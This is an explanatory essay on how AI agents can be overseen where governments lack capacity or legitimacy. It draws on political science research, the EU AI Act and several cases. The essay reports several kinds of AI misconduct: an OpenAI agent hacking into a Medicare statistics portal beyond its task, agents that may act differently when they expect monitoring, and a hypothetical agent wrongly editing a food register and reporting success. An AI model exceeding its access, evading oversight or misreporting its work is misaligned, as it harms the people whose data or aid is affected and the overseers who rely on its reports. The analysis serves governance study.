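# Overseeing deployed AI agents where state capacity and legitimacy are weak

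## Limited statehood, AI agents and the work of oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with little human input, using tools to do things such as send messages or change records. Overseeing one means finding out what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and making someone change it if it is not. In a country with a strong government, a regulator can do much of this work or compel others to do it. In many places the government cannot, because it shares power with armed groups, aid organisations, foreign funders and technology companies.

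In a district of that kind, the ministry of social affairs might have an office in the main town while an armed group runs the checkpoints on the roads. An aid agency registers displaced families for food and cash, and has put an AI agent on a messaging app so that families can ask questions and report changes without travelling. A woman writes that her household has moved to another village and that her brother has left to look for work. The agent corrects her address but also marks the whole household as departed, and replies that the update is complete. Three weeks later the family's name is missing from the distribution list.

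The ability to notice the error, prove it and stop it from happening to the next family is divided among several parties. The woman notices on the day she goes without food, but she sees only the result and may well blame a clerk. The agency's staff in the capital have her message, the old record and the new one, and could prove what happened within minutes if they had a reason to look. The ministry's officials have neither the agency's data nor safe passage to the village. The company that supplies the model could close the agency's account, but it doesn't know who the woman is. The foreign government that pays for the programme could withhold the next instalment, but it relies on what the agency chooses to report. The armed group could end the whole service by closing a road.

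The case is hypothetical, but its parts exist. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, has piloted AI agents in eight countries through its information service Signpost, and in some of them the agents deal directly with the public. Early pilots met the IRC's quality standards roughly 75% of the time, so staff had to review each answer before it went out. The team behind Signpost has also built digital enrolment systems that place people in housing, according to *Liam Nicoll*, a staff profile published by data.org. UNHCR's *Digital Gateway* (2026) describes a self-service portal that the UN refugee agency runs in seven countries. UNHCR says displaced people can use it to add family members to their records and update their phone numbers and addresses. The portal is ordinary software with forms, and connecting it to an agent, as the scene imagines, would be a short step.

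### Limited statehood

The ministry works in what political scientists call an area of limited statehood. *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) defines statehood as a government's ability to make, implement and enforce rules, together with its legitimate monopoly over the means of violence. Statehood is limited in any part of a country's territory, or any field of policy, where the central authorities "lack the ability to implement and enforce rules and decisions", lack that monopoly, or lack both. Northeast Kenya is one of the paper's territorial examples. Its example of a policy field is taxation in Greece, where the government controls its territory but has been unable to collect taxes properly.

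The second dimension matters a good deal for AI. A government may police every street in its capital and still have nobody who can inspect an AI agent or make a foreign company respond to its inquiries. The definition counts this as limited statehood in one policy field. The term applies only when a government is unable to enforce rules. One that could regulate agents but has decided not to is making a policy choice, which calls for different remedies. The district in the scene has both limits, because the ministry cannot enforce rules on the road and could not enforce rules on the agent even if the road were open.

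Three more familiar labels differ from limited statehood. A *failed state* has more or less lost its monopoly on force, or its capacity to enforce decisions, across the board; Krasner and Risse name Somalia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Afghanistan. Most countries with areas of limited statehood are nowhere near this extreme. *Fragile state* is a looser term, and Krasner and Risse object that the literature usually measures fragility against a democratic, capitalist state under the rule of law. That builds good government into the definition of statehood, so nobody can sensibly ask whether people might get decent services without a strong state. Assuming that a strong state must govern well is just as mistaken. Risse and Stollenwerk (2018), in *Limited Statehood Does Not Equal Civil War*, point out that Nazi Germany was a consolidated state, with full control of the means of violence,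 and offered no security to Jews, homosexuals and others within its borders. A *poor country* has a low income, but its government may still be able to enforce rules. Conversely, Greece and Italy both have areas of limited statehood, including parts of southern Italy, though neither country is poor by world standards.

Statehood comes in degrees. The index behind Krasner and Risse's world map combines the failure of state authority, the share of the country affected by fighting and the government's capacity to raise revenue. They treat countries scoring 0.9 or above as consolidated and those at 0.4 or below as failed or failing, with the large majority in between. Risse and Stollenwerk put the share of countries with some degree of limited statehood at about 85% in 2007. That figure is old and depends on where one draws the line, but the broad point does not depend on the exact number. In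 *Governance Under Anarchy*, Börzel and Risse (2021) likewise treat the consolidated state as the exception and argue that areas of limited statehood can still be well governed.

National scores also hide differences within a country. In Nigeria, Risse and Stollenwerk find very low statehood in the northern state of Yobe and stronger statehood in Ogun, in the south. Yobe is one of three north-eastern states where the IRC runs a teaching chatbot with the state education ministries. AI is therefore already in use in a place that this literature uses as an example, and a ministry there is a partner in the project, whether or not it has the power to police the chatbot.

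### What makes a system an agent

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, decline to supply one and instead require a combination of properties from earlier research:

- **Autonomy:** the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from a user.
- **Goal complexity:** it takes a high-level objective and breaks it into steps. The practical test is at least three tool calls, meaning requests to other software, without step-by-step instructions.
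- **Environmental interaction:** it can change something outside the conversation. The survey looks for write access to a computer and the ability to choose among tools.
- **Generality:** it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

Words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand here for computation and do not imply that the software has intentions, as Staufer and colleagues note.

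The agent in the district would meet the first and third tests, and the second if it looks up a record, edits it and sends a confirmation. It would do less well on generality, because the IRC gives each of its agents a defined role, workflows and limits on what it should know about, and the survey leaves out products built for a single domain. Excluding such products from oversight in weak states would be a mistake, since a narrow agent with permission to edit a food register can do a lot of damage. More general agents are less predictable, because a system that attempts unfamiliar requests can fail in ways that nobody thought to test.

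Two systems from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, help to show how the risk grows when an AI system can act by itself. In both, the output does harm only once a person or procedure acts on it. In Rwanda, GiveDirectly offered recipients a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on WhatsApp, where they could ask how eligibility works or think through a business idea. Bad advice does harm if a recipient follows it. In Malawi, GiveDirectly has worked with phone companies to estimate people's poverty from their phone use; those who make longer calls and international calls, for instance, tend to spend more each day. A wrong estimate does harm when the programme uses it to decide who gets money.

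With an agent, that gap can disappear. Staufer and colleagues also contrast chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their outputs, with agents, which can cause it directly. In the district, the false departure was in the register before anyone had read it. The agent might then cancel the family's ration and have the payment system close the family's account, and each step would be correct given the record it started from. Even if someone later corrected the record, the family would already have missed meals.

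The difference lies more in permissions than in the type of model. If an agency let a poverty score start and stop payments with no human check, the score would have the same direct effect as an agent. If staff approved every edit that an agent proposed, the agent would work much like a drafting aid, as in the IRC's early pilots. An overseer therefore learns more from knowing what a system can change and who has to agree first than from what the organisation calls it.

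### Monitoring, audit and sanction

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, set out what it takes to hold a powerful organisation to account. Some party must have the right to apply a set of standards, judge whether the organisation has met them, and impose sanctions if it has not. That party needs information and the means to punish, and people must broadly accept the standards and the party's authority to apply them. Grant and Keohane had the World Bank, states and multinational companies in mind. Their scheme applies to AI agents only if an organisation answers for the agent, because a fine has no effect on software. That organisation will be the deployer, which puts the agent to work (here the aid agency), or the provider, which develops or hosts the underlying model.

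*Monitoring* is continuing observation of what an agent does. It requires a steady supply of information, such as messages, tool calls, changed records and complaints, but very little power beyond access to that information. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that software can record and score every digital interaction, whereas traditional aid programmes relied on slow, sample-based observation. But the deployer or the provider usually holds the recordings, and products vary in what they show even to their own customers. Of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' survey, 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a usage limit. Logs can also be misleading. In the woman's case, the log would show a request received, a record updated and a confirmation sent. To find the failure, somebody would have to compare the record with her message or with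 the actual situation in the village.

An *audit* is a structured, independent examination of one system that produces documented findings. It can be done once rather than continuously, but it has to go deeper. An auditor would want to see the agent's instructions and permissions, compare a sample of records before and after its edits, and run test messages through it. Such tests might reveal that the agent marks a household as departed whenever a message mentions that a relative has left. The auditor could then document what had looked like one family's bad luck as a fault in the agent. The auditor also needs a way to get access, whether by law, contract or invitation, and enough independence to report findings the deployer would rather keep quiet.

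A *sanction* is any penalty for misconduct, from the loss of an account or a grant to a fine or a court order. Whoever imposes it can rely on another body's findings, but must control something that the deployer or the provider wants to keep. Investigating and sanctioning can be deliberately assigned to different bodies. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala, which Krasner and Risse discuss as a case of authority delegated to outsiders, could investigate major crimes but had to take prosecutions to a Guatemalan official.

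Stopping an agent overlaps with punishing its deployer, but either can happen without the other. The agency might pause its own agent on the first complaint without penalizing anyone, while a fine might arrive months later and leave the agent running. Stopping can also be too broad. On some of the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues examined, the only options were to halt every agent or withdraw the deployment. In the district, that would cut off every family using the app to protect the few whose records were wrong.

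The armed group's power over the road fits none of these categories. Grant and Keohane exclude unilateral force from accountability, even when people describe it as "holding someone accountable", because it rests on no standard or authority that the parties recognise. Closing the road would constrain the agency without showing whether the agent had done wrong.

### Legitimacy

Oversight therefore depends partly on acceptance. *Empirical legitimacy* is the degree to which the people governed actually accept an authority as rightful. *Normative legitimacy* is the degree to which the authority deserves acceptance by some moral or legal standard. An overseer can have either without the other. A UN Security Council resolution may give a foreign mission a sound legal basis, but Krasner and Risse observe that it does not guarantee that important local actors will accept the mission. Obedience does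 not prove acceptance either. Weigand, in *Investigating Legitimacy in the Political Order of Conflict torn spaces*, treats force and legitimacy as separate sources of obedience where several authorities compete, so a driver who stops at a checkpoint may do so out of respect or fear. Risse and Stollenwerk, in *Legitimacy in Areas of Limited Statehood*, stress that the same authority may enjoy high legitimacy in one part of a country and none in another.

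Krasner and Risse take a further distinction between two sources of acceptance from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. *Input legitimacy* comes from having a say in how an authority makes its rules, and *output legitimacy* comes from good results, or at first from the expectation of them. Families in the district would give the agency input legitimacy if they had helped to decide which changes the agent may make without a human check, and output legitimacy if the register were accurate and the food arrived.

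Grant and Keohane describe two traditions of accountability, which differ on whose say counts. In one, power-holders answer to the people their decisions affect, and in the other, to those who entrusted them with power. The woman belongs to the first group and the agency's funder to the second. A yearly report that satisfies the funder may do nothing for her, and both can sincerely ask for "accountability" but mean different things.

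Weak capacity and weak legitimacy often appear together, but they are separate conditions. In South Africa in the 2000s, multinational companies had the money and organisation to run HIV/AIDS programmes. The carmaker Daimler ran one that covered workers, their families and local communities. But President Thabo Mbeki's government discredited such programmes as incompatible with domestic beliefs about the causes of the epidemic and its proper treatment. According to Krasner and Risse, the car and mining companies' efforts worked only once the government backed them. In central Somalia, by contrast, the state had been virtually absent for two decades, yet outside organisations managed to provide tuberculosis treatment, for which they had funding and, crucially, local acceptance.

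Neither case involved AI, and treating patients is a different job from checking on an organisation that treats them, but it is still reasonable to expect the same split among overseers. A foreign audit firm could have a copy of every log and find that no family will talk to it, while a council of elders might hear about the missing rations within a day but be unable to see what the agent did.

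## What common oversight proposals take for granted

Most rules and proposals for overseeing AI agents come from places where a government can make companies answer to it. The rules work only under certain conditions, and seven of these matter a good deal where the state is weak:

1. Someone in authority knows which agents are running.
2. Records of what the agents do reach the overseer.
3. An independent auditor can get access to an agent, and somebody pays for the work.
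4. People whom an agent harms can complain safely and get a hearing.
5. The threat of a penalty is credible.
6. People accept the overseer, and the overseer is not itself a source of the harm.
7. A state that lacks capacity can build it or borrow it.

No law lists these assumptions, so they are inferred here from what would have to be true for each legal duty to work.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains the fullest set of duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the Act fits agents. The Act follows the pattern of European product safety law, in which a company checks its product before selling it. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include both safety components of certain regulated products and AI systems meant for any of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration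 of justice. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many may not be high-risk.

The Act also distinguishes between model providers, which supply general-purpose models, and system providers, which build applications on them. If the Act applied in the district with the faulty food register and the aid agency had built the agent itself, the agency would probably be both system provider and deployer. The high-risk duties are law but do not yet apply, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Its 24 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

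Singapore wrote its framework specifically for agents and released it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and knew of no other formal framework devoted to agents.

### Knowing what agents do

Providers must enter a high-risk system in a central database before it goes on the EU market. Public bodies that deploy such systems have further registration duties. Companies that train the largest models must notify the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, when they expect a model to reach the threshold for "systemic risk".

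A register of this kind works only if providers can tell that their products belong in it. In 2023, experts at the AppliedAI Initiative tried to sort 106 uses of AI into the draft Act's risk categories and could not conclusively place nearly 40% of them. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would help, since they treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, not just in the terms of service.

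Singapore's definition leaves a similar question open. It covers systems that plan over several steps to reach a set objective, but its drafters acknowledge that there is no consensus on what an agent is. Their examples of an agent's actions include searching the web and creating files. Anyone keeping a register based on this definition would have to include a lot of ordinary office software or narrow the definition.

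The definition also refers to a goal that a user has set. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) likewise says, in legal terms, that the human user chooses the goal and the agent works out the means. To hold the user responsible, an authority must first be able to find them.

An authority that knows about an agent also needs to know what the agent does. The EU Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and monitor the systems according to the provider's instructions. Regulators may demand documents and data, but they often need a reason to look, and they must rely on companies for much of their information about failures. System providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system. They must then investigate it, but they have no specific duty to report their findings. The scheme therefore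 depends on a company noticing the incident, recognising that it is serious and telling the right office.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for such records. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its reasoning when asked, but the explanation may not match what led to the decision.

An audit would go beyond the company's own account, but for most high-risk systems the provider assesses its own product before sale. The Act requires an external assessor only in limited circumstances. After sale, authorities can visit without notice, buy samples to take apart and, under certain conditions, examine source code. The Code of Practice also gives independent evaluators an important role in assessing the most powerful models.

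Oversight proposals that rely on independent evaluators assume that these evaluators exist, that companies will give them access and that someone can afford them. Independent audits are scarce where no law requires them. Skilled evaluators are also expensive to hire. METR, which evaluates advanced models, offers research engineers and other technical staff between $200,000 and $340,000 a year.

### Complaints and penalties

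Under the EU AI Act, citizens can complain about an AI system to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, and to explain the system's role. EU whistleblower law protects insiders who report violations. Individuals may have claims under other EU laws, but the Act itself gives them no right to sue, so its enforcement falls almost entirely on the authorities.

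People can use these rights only if they know that an AI system was involved, can find the right office, and believe that complaining will not make matters worse. The woman whose household disappeared from the food register would have had to meet all three conditions.

If a complaint proves justified, the authorities can fine the company or order it to withdraw its system. They can also ask other businesses to block customers' connection to the system. Providers and platforms can sometimes cut off a customer under their own terms, without waiting for a regulator.

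A fine is a threat only if the authority can collect it, and even the European Commission has limited power to enforce its decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman's observation that the Commission can impose penalties but cannot physically coerce a company that refuses to cooperate. It needs national authorities to do that. A company with offices and customers in the EU still has good reason to comply, because it has a lot to lose.

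### Trusting and equipping the overseer

The Act gives public authorities considerable powers, including the power to enter business premises and to access datasets that may contain information on thousands of people. Its drafters expected companies and the public to accept those powers as legitimate, and expected officials to use them for the stated purpose.

However, public authorities can also be deployers. A ministry may use an agent to sort applications while another office of the same government checks whether the agent is fair. Outsiders can look up high-risk systems in the EU database in most areas, but entries for law enforcement and migration are not public. Someone worried about a system at the border would therefore have to rely on officials to check other officials. This can work if the checkers are independent and people believe they are.

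Checking and enforcement both take money and skilled staff. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should expand regulators' expertise and operational capacity as well as improve the rules. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 full-time posts for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. A German draft law proposed 100 for the national authority. All these proposals assume that the government has the money and can find skilled people to hire.

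Governments can also rely on outsiders for some of the capacity. The Act uses a Scientific Panel that can alert the AI Office to risks, and the Code uses outside evaluators. Because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, a country with no AI regulator might also hope to benefit from European enforcement. In either case, the government needs outsiders whose interests are close enough to its own.

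### Where the EU Act fits agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues find three weaknesses in the Act even within the EU. They analyzed the law and the institutions behind it rather than its enforcement, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

The EU AI Act has been called "artifact-centric" because it attaches duties to a particular model or system. It classifies systems largely by their intended use, and general-purpose models largely by the computing power used to train them. But an agent's risks depend just as much on where it works, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to change.

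Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending business in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave generous discounts to employees who pressed for them. It later did much better there with improved models and better oversight tools. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An inspector who had approved it in Anthropic's office would have learned little about how it would handle journalists at the newspaper.

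If the aid agency in the district let its agent stop payments as well as edit addresses, the risk would increase. But the model would be the same and the provider's stated purpose might not change, so there might be no additional duties.

Some of the Act's technical requirements also suit fixed products better than agents. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, which presumes that someone can identify the right answer. An agent distributing scarce housing assistance may have to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly correct.

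The Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can interrupt them and override their output. These controls help only when someone can recognise the trouble in time, and some of an agent's actions are irreversible. The Act also does not clearly oblige deployers to put the controls into practice, which is a serious omission because the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

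California and New York place heavier duties on large developers instead of classifying each system. Their laws avoid some of the difficulty of classification, but they may miss capable agents that smaller companies and organisations, such as aid agencies, build or deploy.

The second weakness is what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". Several organisations shape what an agent does, and none has a complete view of it. The model's developer knows most about how the model fails but cannot anticipate every setting in which people will use it. The deployer knows the setting but depends on the developer for information about the model, and the Act's disclosure duties are too general to supply what the deployer needs. Companies that make the tools an agent uses may be neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act leaves their role mostly to private contracts. In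 the district, the firm behind the payment system could be in that position.

Reed and colleagues reach a similar view after studying the EU Act, data protection law, and British regulation of online platforms and financial services. Regulators assume that an organisation's staff can foresee and control the risks of their work, and hold the organisation responsible on that basis. When the organisation uses an agent, its staff may be unable to do either. A supplier may have kept a risk confidential or failed to notice it, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' products interact.

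Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility for an agent with its user, while making developers and others in the supply chain answer for the risks they shape. They think that comparing the user to an employer who answers for staff gets the law only partly right, because liability for both human agents and machines depends on what people could foresee and which precautions they took. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded their research, but a proposal to place more responsibility on suppliers does not obviously favour it.

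The third weakness is limited institutional capacity. Regulators get much of their information before a product goes on sale or in periodic reports, and this information can be out of date once an agent has new tasks or tools. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research indicating that agents may appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise, so occasional inspections may be unreliable.

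Closer observation would require specialists whom the EU has trouble hiring. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and most of its six units did work other than enforcing the rules on agents. METR employs 30 people mainly to study one class of risk, the dangers of advanced models acting as agents. Senior technical posts at the AI Office pay a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. It is also unclear how the AI Office will obtain the computing power it needs to test the most advanced models. Even an office backed by the European Commission faces these constraints, though staff numbers do not measure how well an authority works.

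### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the delay, based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

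The agent was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The AI agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

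OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's first message to the agency.

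The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor, though he called the incident "completely unacceptable". Had the agent taken patients' records, the same 83 days would have been far more harmful.

The case shows how much can go wrong in a country with a capable government. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the unauthorised access in the company's internal training and evaluation; the agent was not a product on sale in Australia. A register like the EU's would probably have missed the agent, because providers register high-risk systems before putting them on the market. OpenAI held the records but still took up to eight weeks to identify the breach in them.

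The law was also uncertain. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new regulations might require AI companies to report such breaches, which suggests that they had no equivalent duty in June. In November, when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

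The fair comparison for oversight in a weak state is therefore with real authorities such as the AI Office and Services Australia, which have too few specialists or learn of a breach only because a company chooses to email them. No regulator knows every agent and hears about every failure immediately, so it would be unfair to hold a weak state to that standard.

Strong states still have a considerable advantage, as Australia's response to the email showed. Services Australia had a security centre working around the clock to investigate the claim. Albanese could raise the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI apologised publicly. The government commissioned a review, accepted its 18 recommendations and announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. One recommendation was to consider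 a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, which would place responsibility on one of the many parties involved. A ministry in a weak state might receive the same email and have no way to verify it or to make the company do anything more.

Australia's plans do not settle who will test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers. The society wanted clear requirements for the people who do this work.

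## What research has found about governing without a strong state

Political scientists have studied what places without Australia's powers can still achieve, mostly in health, water, schooling and security. Their studies are not about AI agents, but they test the belief, which underlies most oversight proposals, that public work of this kind needs a capable state.

Much of the research comes from a centre at the Freie Universität Berlin, partly in a joint project with Stanford. The researchers share definitions and often data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

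### Statehood and public services

*Taking the State (Back) Out?* (Lee, Walter-Drop and Wiesel, 2014) compared more than 150 countries on six kinds of public service. It found "remarkably little evidence" of a consistent relationship between a government's ability to enforce rules and how well its country does on these services.

Krasner and Risse plot service provision against their index of statehood, which does not itself measure services. Consolidated states, which score 0.9 or above, provide services in most areas. Failed or failing states, which score 0.4 or below, do badly, especially on health, infrastructure and economic subsistence, though some services still reach people. Between those thresholds, provision varies enormously, and a country's score does little to predict how well it will provide services. Differences in income per head and in democracy do not explain the variation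 either.

The finding therefore applies to the middle of the range. It undermines the idea that each small gain in state capacity brings a matching gain in services, but it gives no reason to think that a consolidated state is useless or that state collapse does no damage.

*The Pillars of Governance* (Lee, Walter-Drop and Wiesel, 2016) sets out a similar analysis in more detail. Although the paper is dated 2016, a footnote refers to a May 2012 data release as still to come, so the paper is better read as a companion to the article than as a new test of it. It uses three measures of statehood. The first is control over force, based on the same kinds of record as the index. The second is a commercial rating of the quality of the bureaucracy. The third is the ability to enforce rules, measured by the cost of pursuing a standard commercial claim in court as a share of the sum at stake.

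In the working paper, Lee and colleagues measured services by results that almost anyone would want: few violent deaths, well-nourished children, long lives, small school classes, electricity at home and clean air. They then estimated how well statehood predicted these results after allowing for income, inequality, type of government, foreign aid and several other differences between countries.

None of the three measures had a statistically significant link with the combined score for services. The best predictor was the proportion of girls in primary school, which may well be a proxy for many other features of a society. Results for individual services were more mixed. Countries with better bureaucracies had more internet users and better access to safe water. Control over force at first appeared unrelated to violent deaths, because Honduras, Venezuela and El Salvador scored well on it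 but had more than 60 homicides per 100,000 people. A link appeared when the researchers used a method that gives such outliers less weight.

The finding of "no significant link" is also weaker than it sounds. When Lee and colleagues combined their three measures of statehood into one, a country one standard deviation higher on it tended to score about 0.27 standard deviations higher on services, other things being equal. That association is modest, but the full analysis covered only 75 countries, so it could have missed a real effect. Good bureaucracies and high incomes are also so closely correlated that the data can hardly separate their effects, and the weakest states tend to have the least reliable statistics. Lee and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that the state doesn't matter.

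The analysis also stops at national figures. In *Measuring Statehood on a Sub-National Level*, Heucher, Linke-Behrens and Schettler (2017) accept that the link is weaker than people used to assume, but only for whole countries, and they write that nobody knew how it looked within a country. A chapter in the same paper tries to fill part of this gap by scoring each of Nigeria's 36 states and its capital territory using records of battles and official theft data. A similar score for the district with the faulty food register would be more useful than the national average, but someone would have to collect the data in a place that officials cannot safely visit.

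Of the six outcomes, clean air is the closest to oversight, because reducing pollution usually means making polluters act against their wishes. Lee and colleagues expected the ability to enforce rules to predict cleaner air and were puzzled to find no reliable link. This does not show that regulation works without enforcement, because their model explained only about a fifth of the variation in pollution and they had no good data on what each country's industry produces or which fuels it burns.

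The services in Krasner and Risse's chart also don't include human rights or the rule of law. Overseeing an AI agent means protecting individuals from the mistakes of an organisation with power over them, which is closer to the rule of law than to running a clinic. So even if services depend little on statehood in the middle of the range, oversight may depend on it much more.

### What separates success from failure

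If the strength of the state does not explain which efforts succeed, something else must. Krasner and Risse reviewed studies of foreign governments, charities, companies and international bodies working where the state was weak, and arranged their conclusions as a decision tree with three questions:

1. Do the local and national actors who matter accept the effort as legitimate? If not, it fails, however simple the task and however generous the funding.
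2. If they accept it, is the task simple? A simple task can succeed with modest money and organisation.
3. If the task is complex, are the institutions behind it strong? With strong institutions it can succeed, and without them it fails.

*Task complexity* depends on how many separate interventions a task needs and how many organisations someone must coordinate. Vaccination with a single injection is among the simplest public tasks. In the early 2000s, an international vaccine alliance immunised about half of Sierra Leone's children during the civil war. Rebuilding a country's courts, police and ministries all at once is among the most complex tasks, and outsiders almost never manage it. Narrower agreements, such as the one that created Guatemala's crime commission, have done better.

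Krasner and Risse define strong institutions as those with adequate funding, precise rules about who decides and who owes what, enough monitoring (preferably by an independent body), and room to adapt to local conditions. A host state with some capacity can provide part of this. Where the state cannot, detailed contracts among the outside organisations may provide it instead.

*External Actors and the Provision of Public Health Services in Somalia* (Schaeferhoff, 2014) compared health projects in three regions: Somaliland, which has a more or less functioning government of its own; Puntland; and the war-torn South-Central region. Malaria prevention, which included handing out bednets, and tuberculosis control worked in all three. The HIV/AIDS project achieved substantial results only in Somaliland.

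The two counts help explain the pattern. One organisation can hand over a bed net in a single visit. Tuberculosis treatment takes a long time and so requires more interventions, but one provider can still deliver all of it. Krasner and Risse class AIDS treatment as complex, and in Somaliland foreign programmes could combine their money with what capacity the government had.

However, the comparison does not isolate complexity as the cause. Krasner and Risse also report that HIV/AIDS treatment had no chance in Puntland and the south-east because political leaders and the population saw any engagement with the disease as illegitimate. Those projects failed at the first question in their decision tree, so they provide no evidence on the third. Somaliland also had a more capable government than the other regions, and that government was willing to back the programme. Schaeferhoff too names both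 state capacity and legitimacy as factors, and three regions are too few to show how much each contributed.

A second comparison, by the political scientist Marianne Beisheim and colleagues, looks more directly at institutions. It covers ten projects run by two international public-private partnerships in South Asia and East Africa, including water and sanitation systems meant to last and school meals with added nutrients. According to Krasner and Risse's summary, well-funded partnerships with firm rules on obligations and monitoring delivered these complex services, while those with less money and looser rules failed. The successful projects also won local acceptance and could adjust to local problems. The sample is small, and the better-funded projects also seem to have had firmer rules, so here too it is hard to tell whether money or rules mattered more.

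In this research, monitoring matters because it helps a service succeed. A funder that wants the food to arrive therefore has a practical reason to watch how an AI agent edits the food register, even if no AI law requires it.

### Why anyone would cooperate

Krasner and Risse's questions are less useful for explaining why a company or charity would accept a burden in the first place. In a strong state, one reason is the *shadow of hierarchy*, the background threat that the state will impose rules if private parties do not behave. Companies may negotiate a voluntary standard because they expect a binding law to be worse, and the same threat then discourages them from breaking the agreement. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI has a similar threat behind it, since a company that refuses to sign is still subject to the AI Act.

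Börzel (2010) describes a dilemma in *Governance with/out Government*: the weaker a government is, the more it needs private parties to take on public work and the less able it is to compel them. Weak governments may also avoid cooperating for fear that a partner with far greater resources will capture them. A ministry with no AI specialists could reasonably fear this from a large provider that offers to help draft its rules.

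Companies and charities do provide services in such places, so something else must sometimes replace the threat. Börzel (2012) discusses four candidates in *How Much Statehood Does it Take*, drawing partly on earlier work with Risse. Each is a *functional equivalent*, meaning something other than a strong state that does the same job.

One is the prospect that nobody else will act, which Börzel calls the shadow of anarchy. The companies behind South Africa's HIV/AIDS programmes acted partly because they needed healthy workers and the public health system was not protecting them. The aid agency in the district might likewise test its own AI agent, because wrong records waste food and no regulator will test it. But self-interest gives the agency a reason to look only for errors that hurt it. If the agent wrongly removes families from the list, the agency may notice only that the list is shorter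 and its costs are lower.

The threat can also come from a strong state elsewhere. A company's home government may require it to meet environmental or other standards wherever it operates, and foreign governments and international organisations can put pressure on charities as well as companies. For an AI agent, such pressure is most likely to come from the funder, which can withdraw its money, and from the country where the provider is based.

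The other two equivalents work through markets and communities. Campaigners can shame a company whose customers care how it behaves, and this works best when the company has a well-known brand. Local communities have their own standards and can penalize companies that ignore them. In Nigeria's Niger Delta, residents joined international campaigners against the oil company Shell. Shell then embraced the principles of corporate social responsibility, but whether it followed them in the Delta remained in dispute.

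A provider with a famous chatbot has a reputation to protect, but a little-known contractor might run an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run without the provider's knowledge. Foreign consumers would probably never hear of that contractor, so any pressure would have to come from its funders or people in the district.

In the 2012 paper, Börzel also cautions that all four equivalents still seem to rely on a strong state somewhere, though it can be a foreign one. Home-country laws need a government that enforces them, and the customers who punish a brand mostly live in consolidated states. Community pressure works best when foreign governments or international organisations take it up. Even a charity that wants no help needs enough security and passable roads for its staff to move around.

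For AI agents, this means asking whether any strong state has an interest in what happens in the district, rather than whether the local ministry is strong. The answer will vary with the funder and the provider. Börzel adds that areas of limited statehood usually have many parties exercising authority, including armed groups, but no settled division of labour and nobody able to impose one, a problem the district shares.

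In their 2021 book, Börzel and Risse argue that social trust matters for governance, along with legitimacy and well-designed institutions. People who trust each other can share work and keep agreements without anyone enforcing them. However, such trust is often personal and may not extend beyond a village or kinship group. It could help families compare their records and bring a complaint together, but it is less likely to constrain a provider on another continent whose staff they will never meet.

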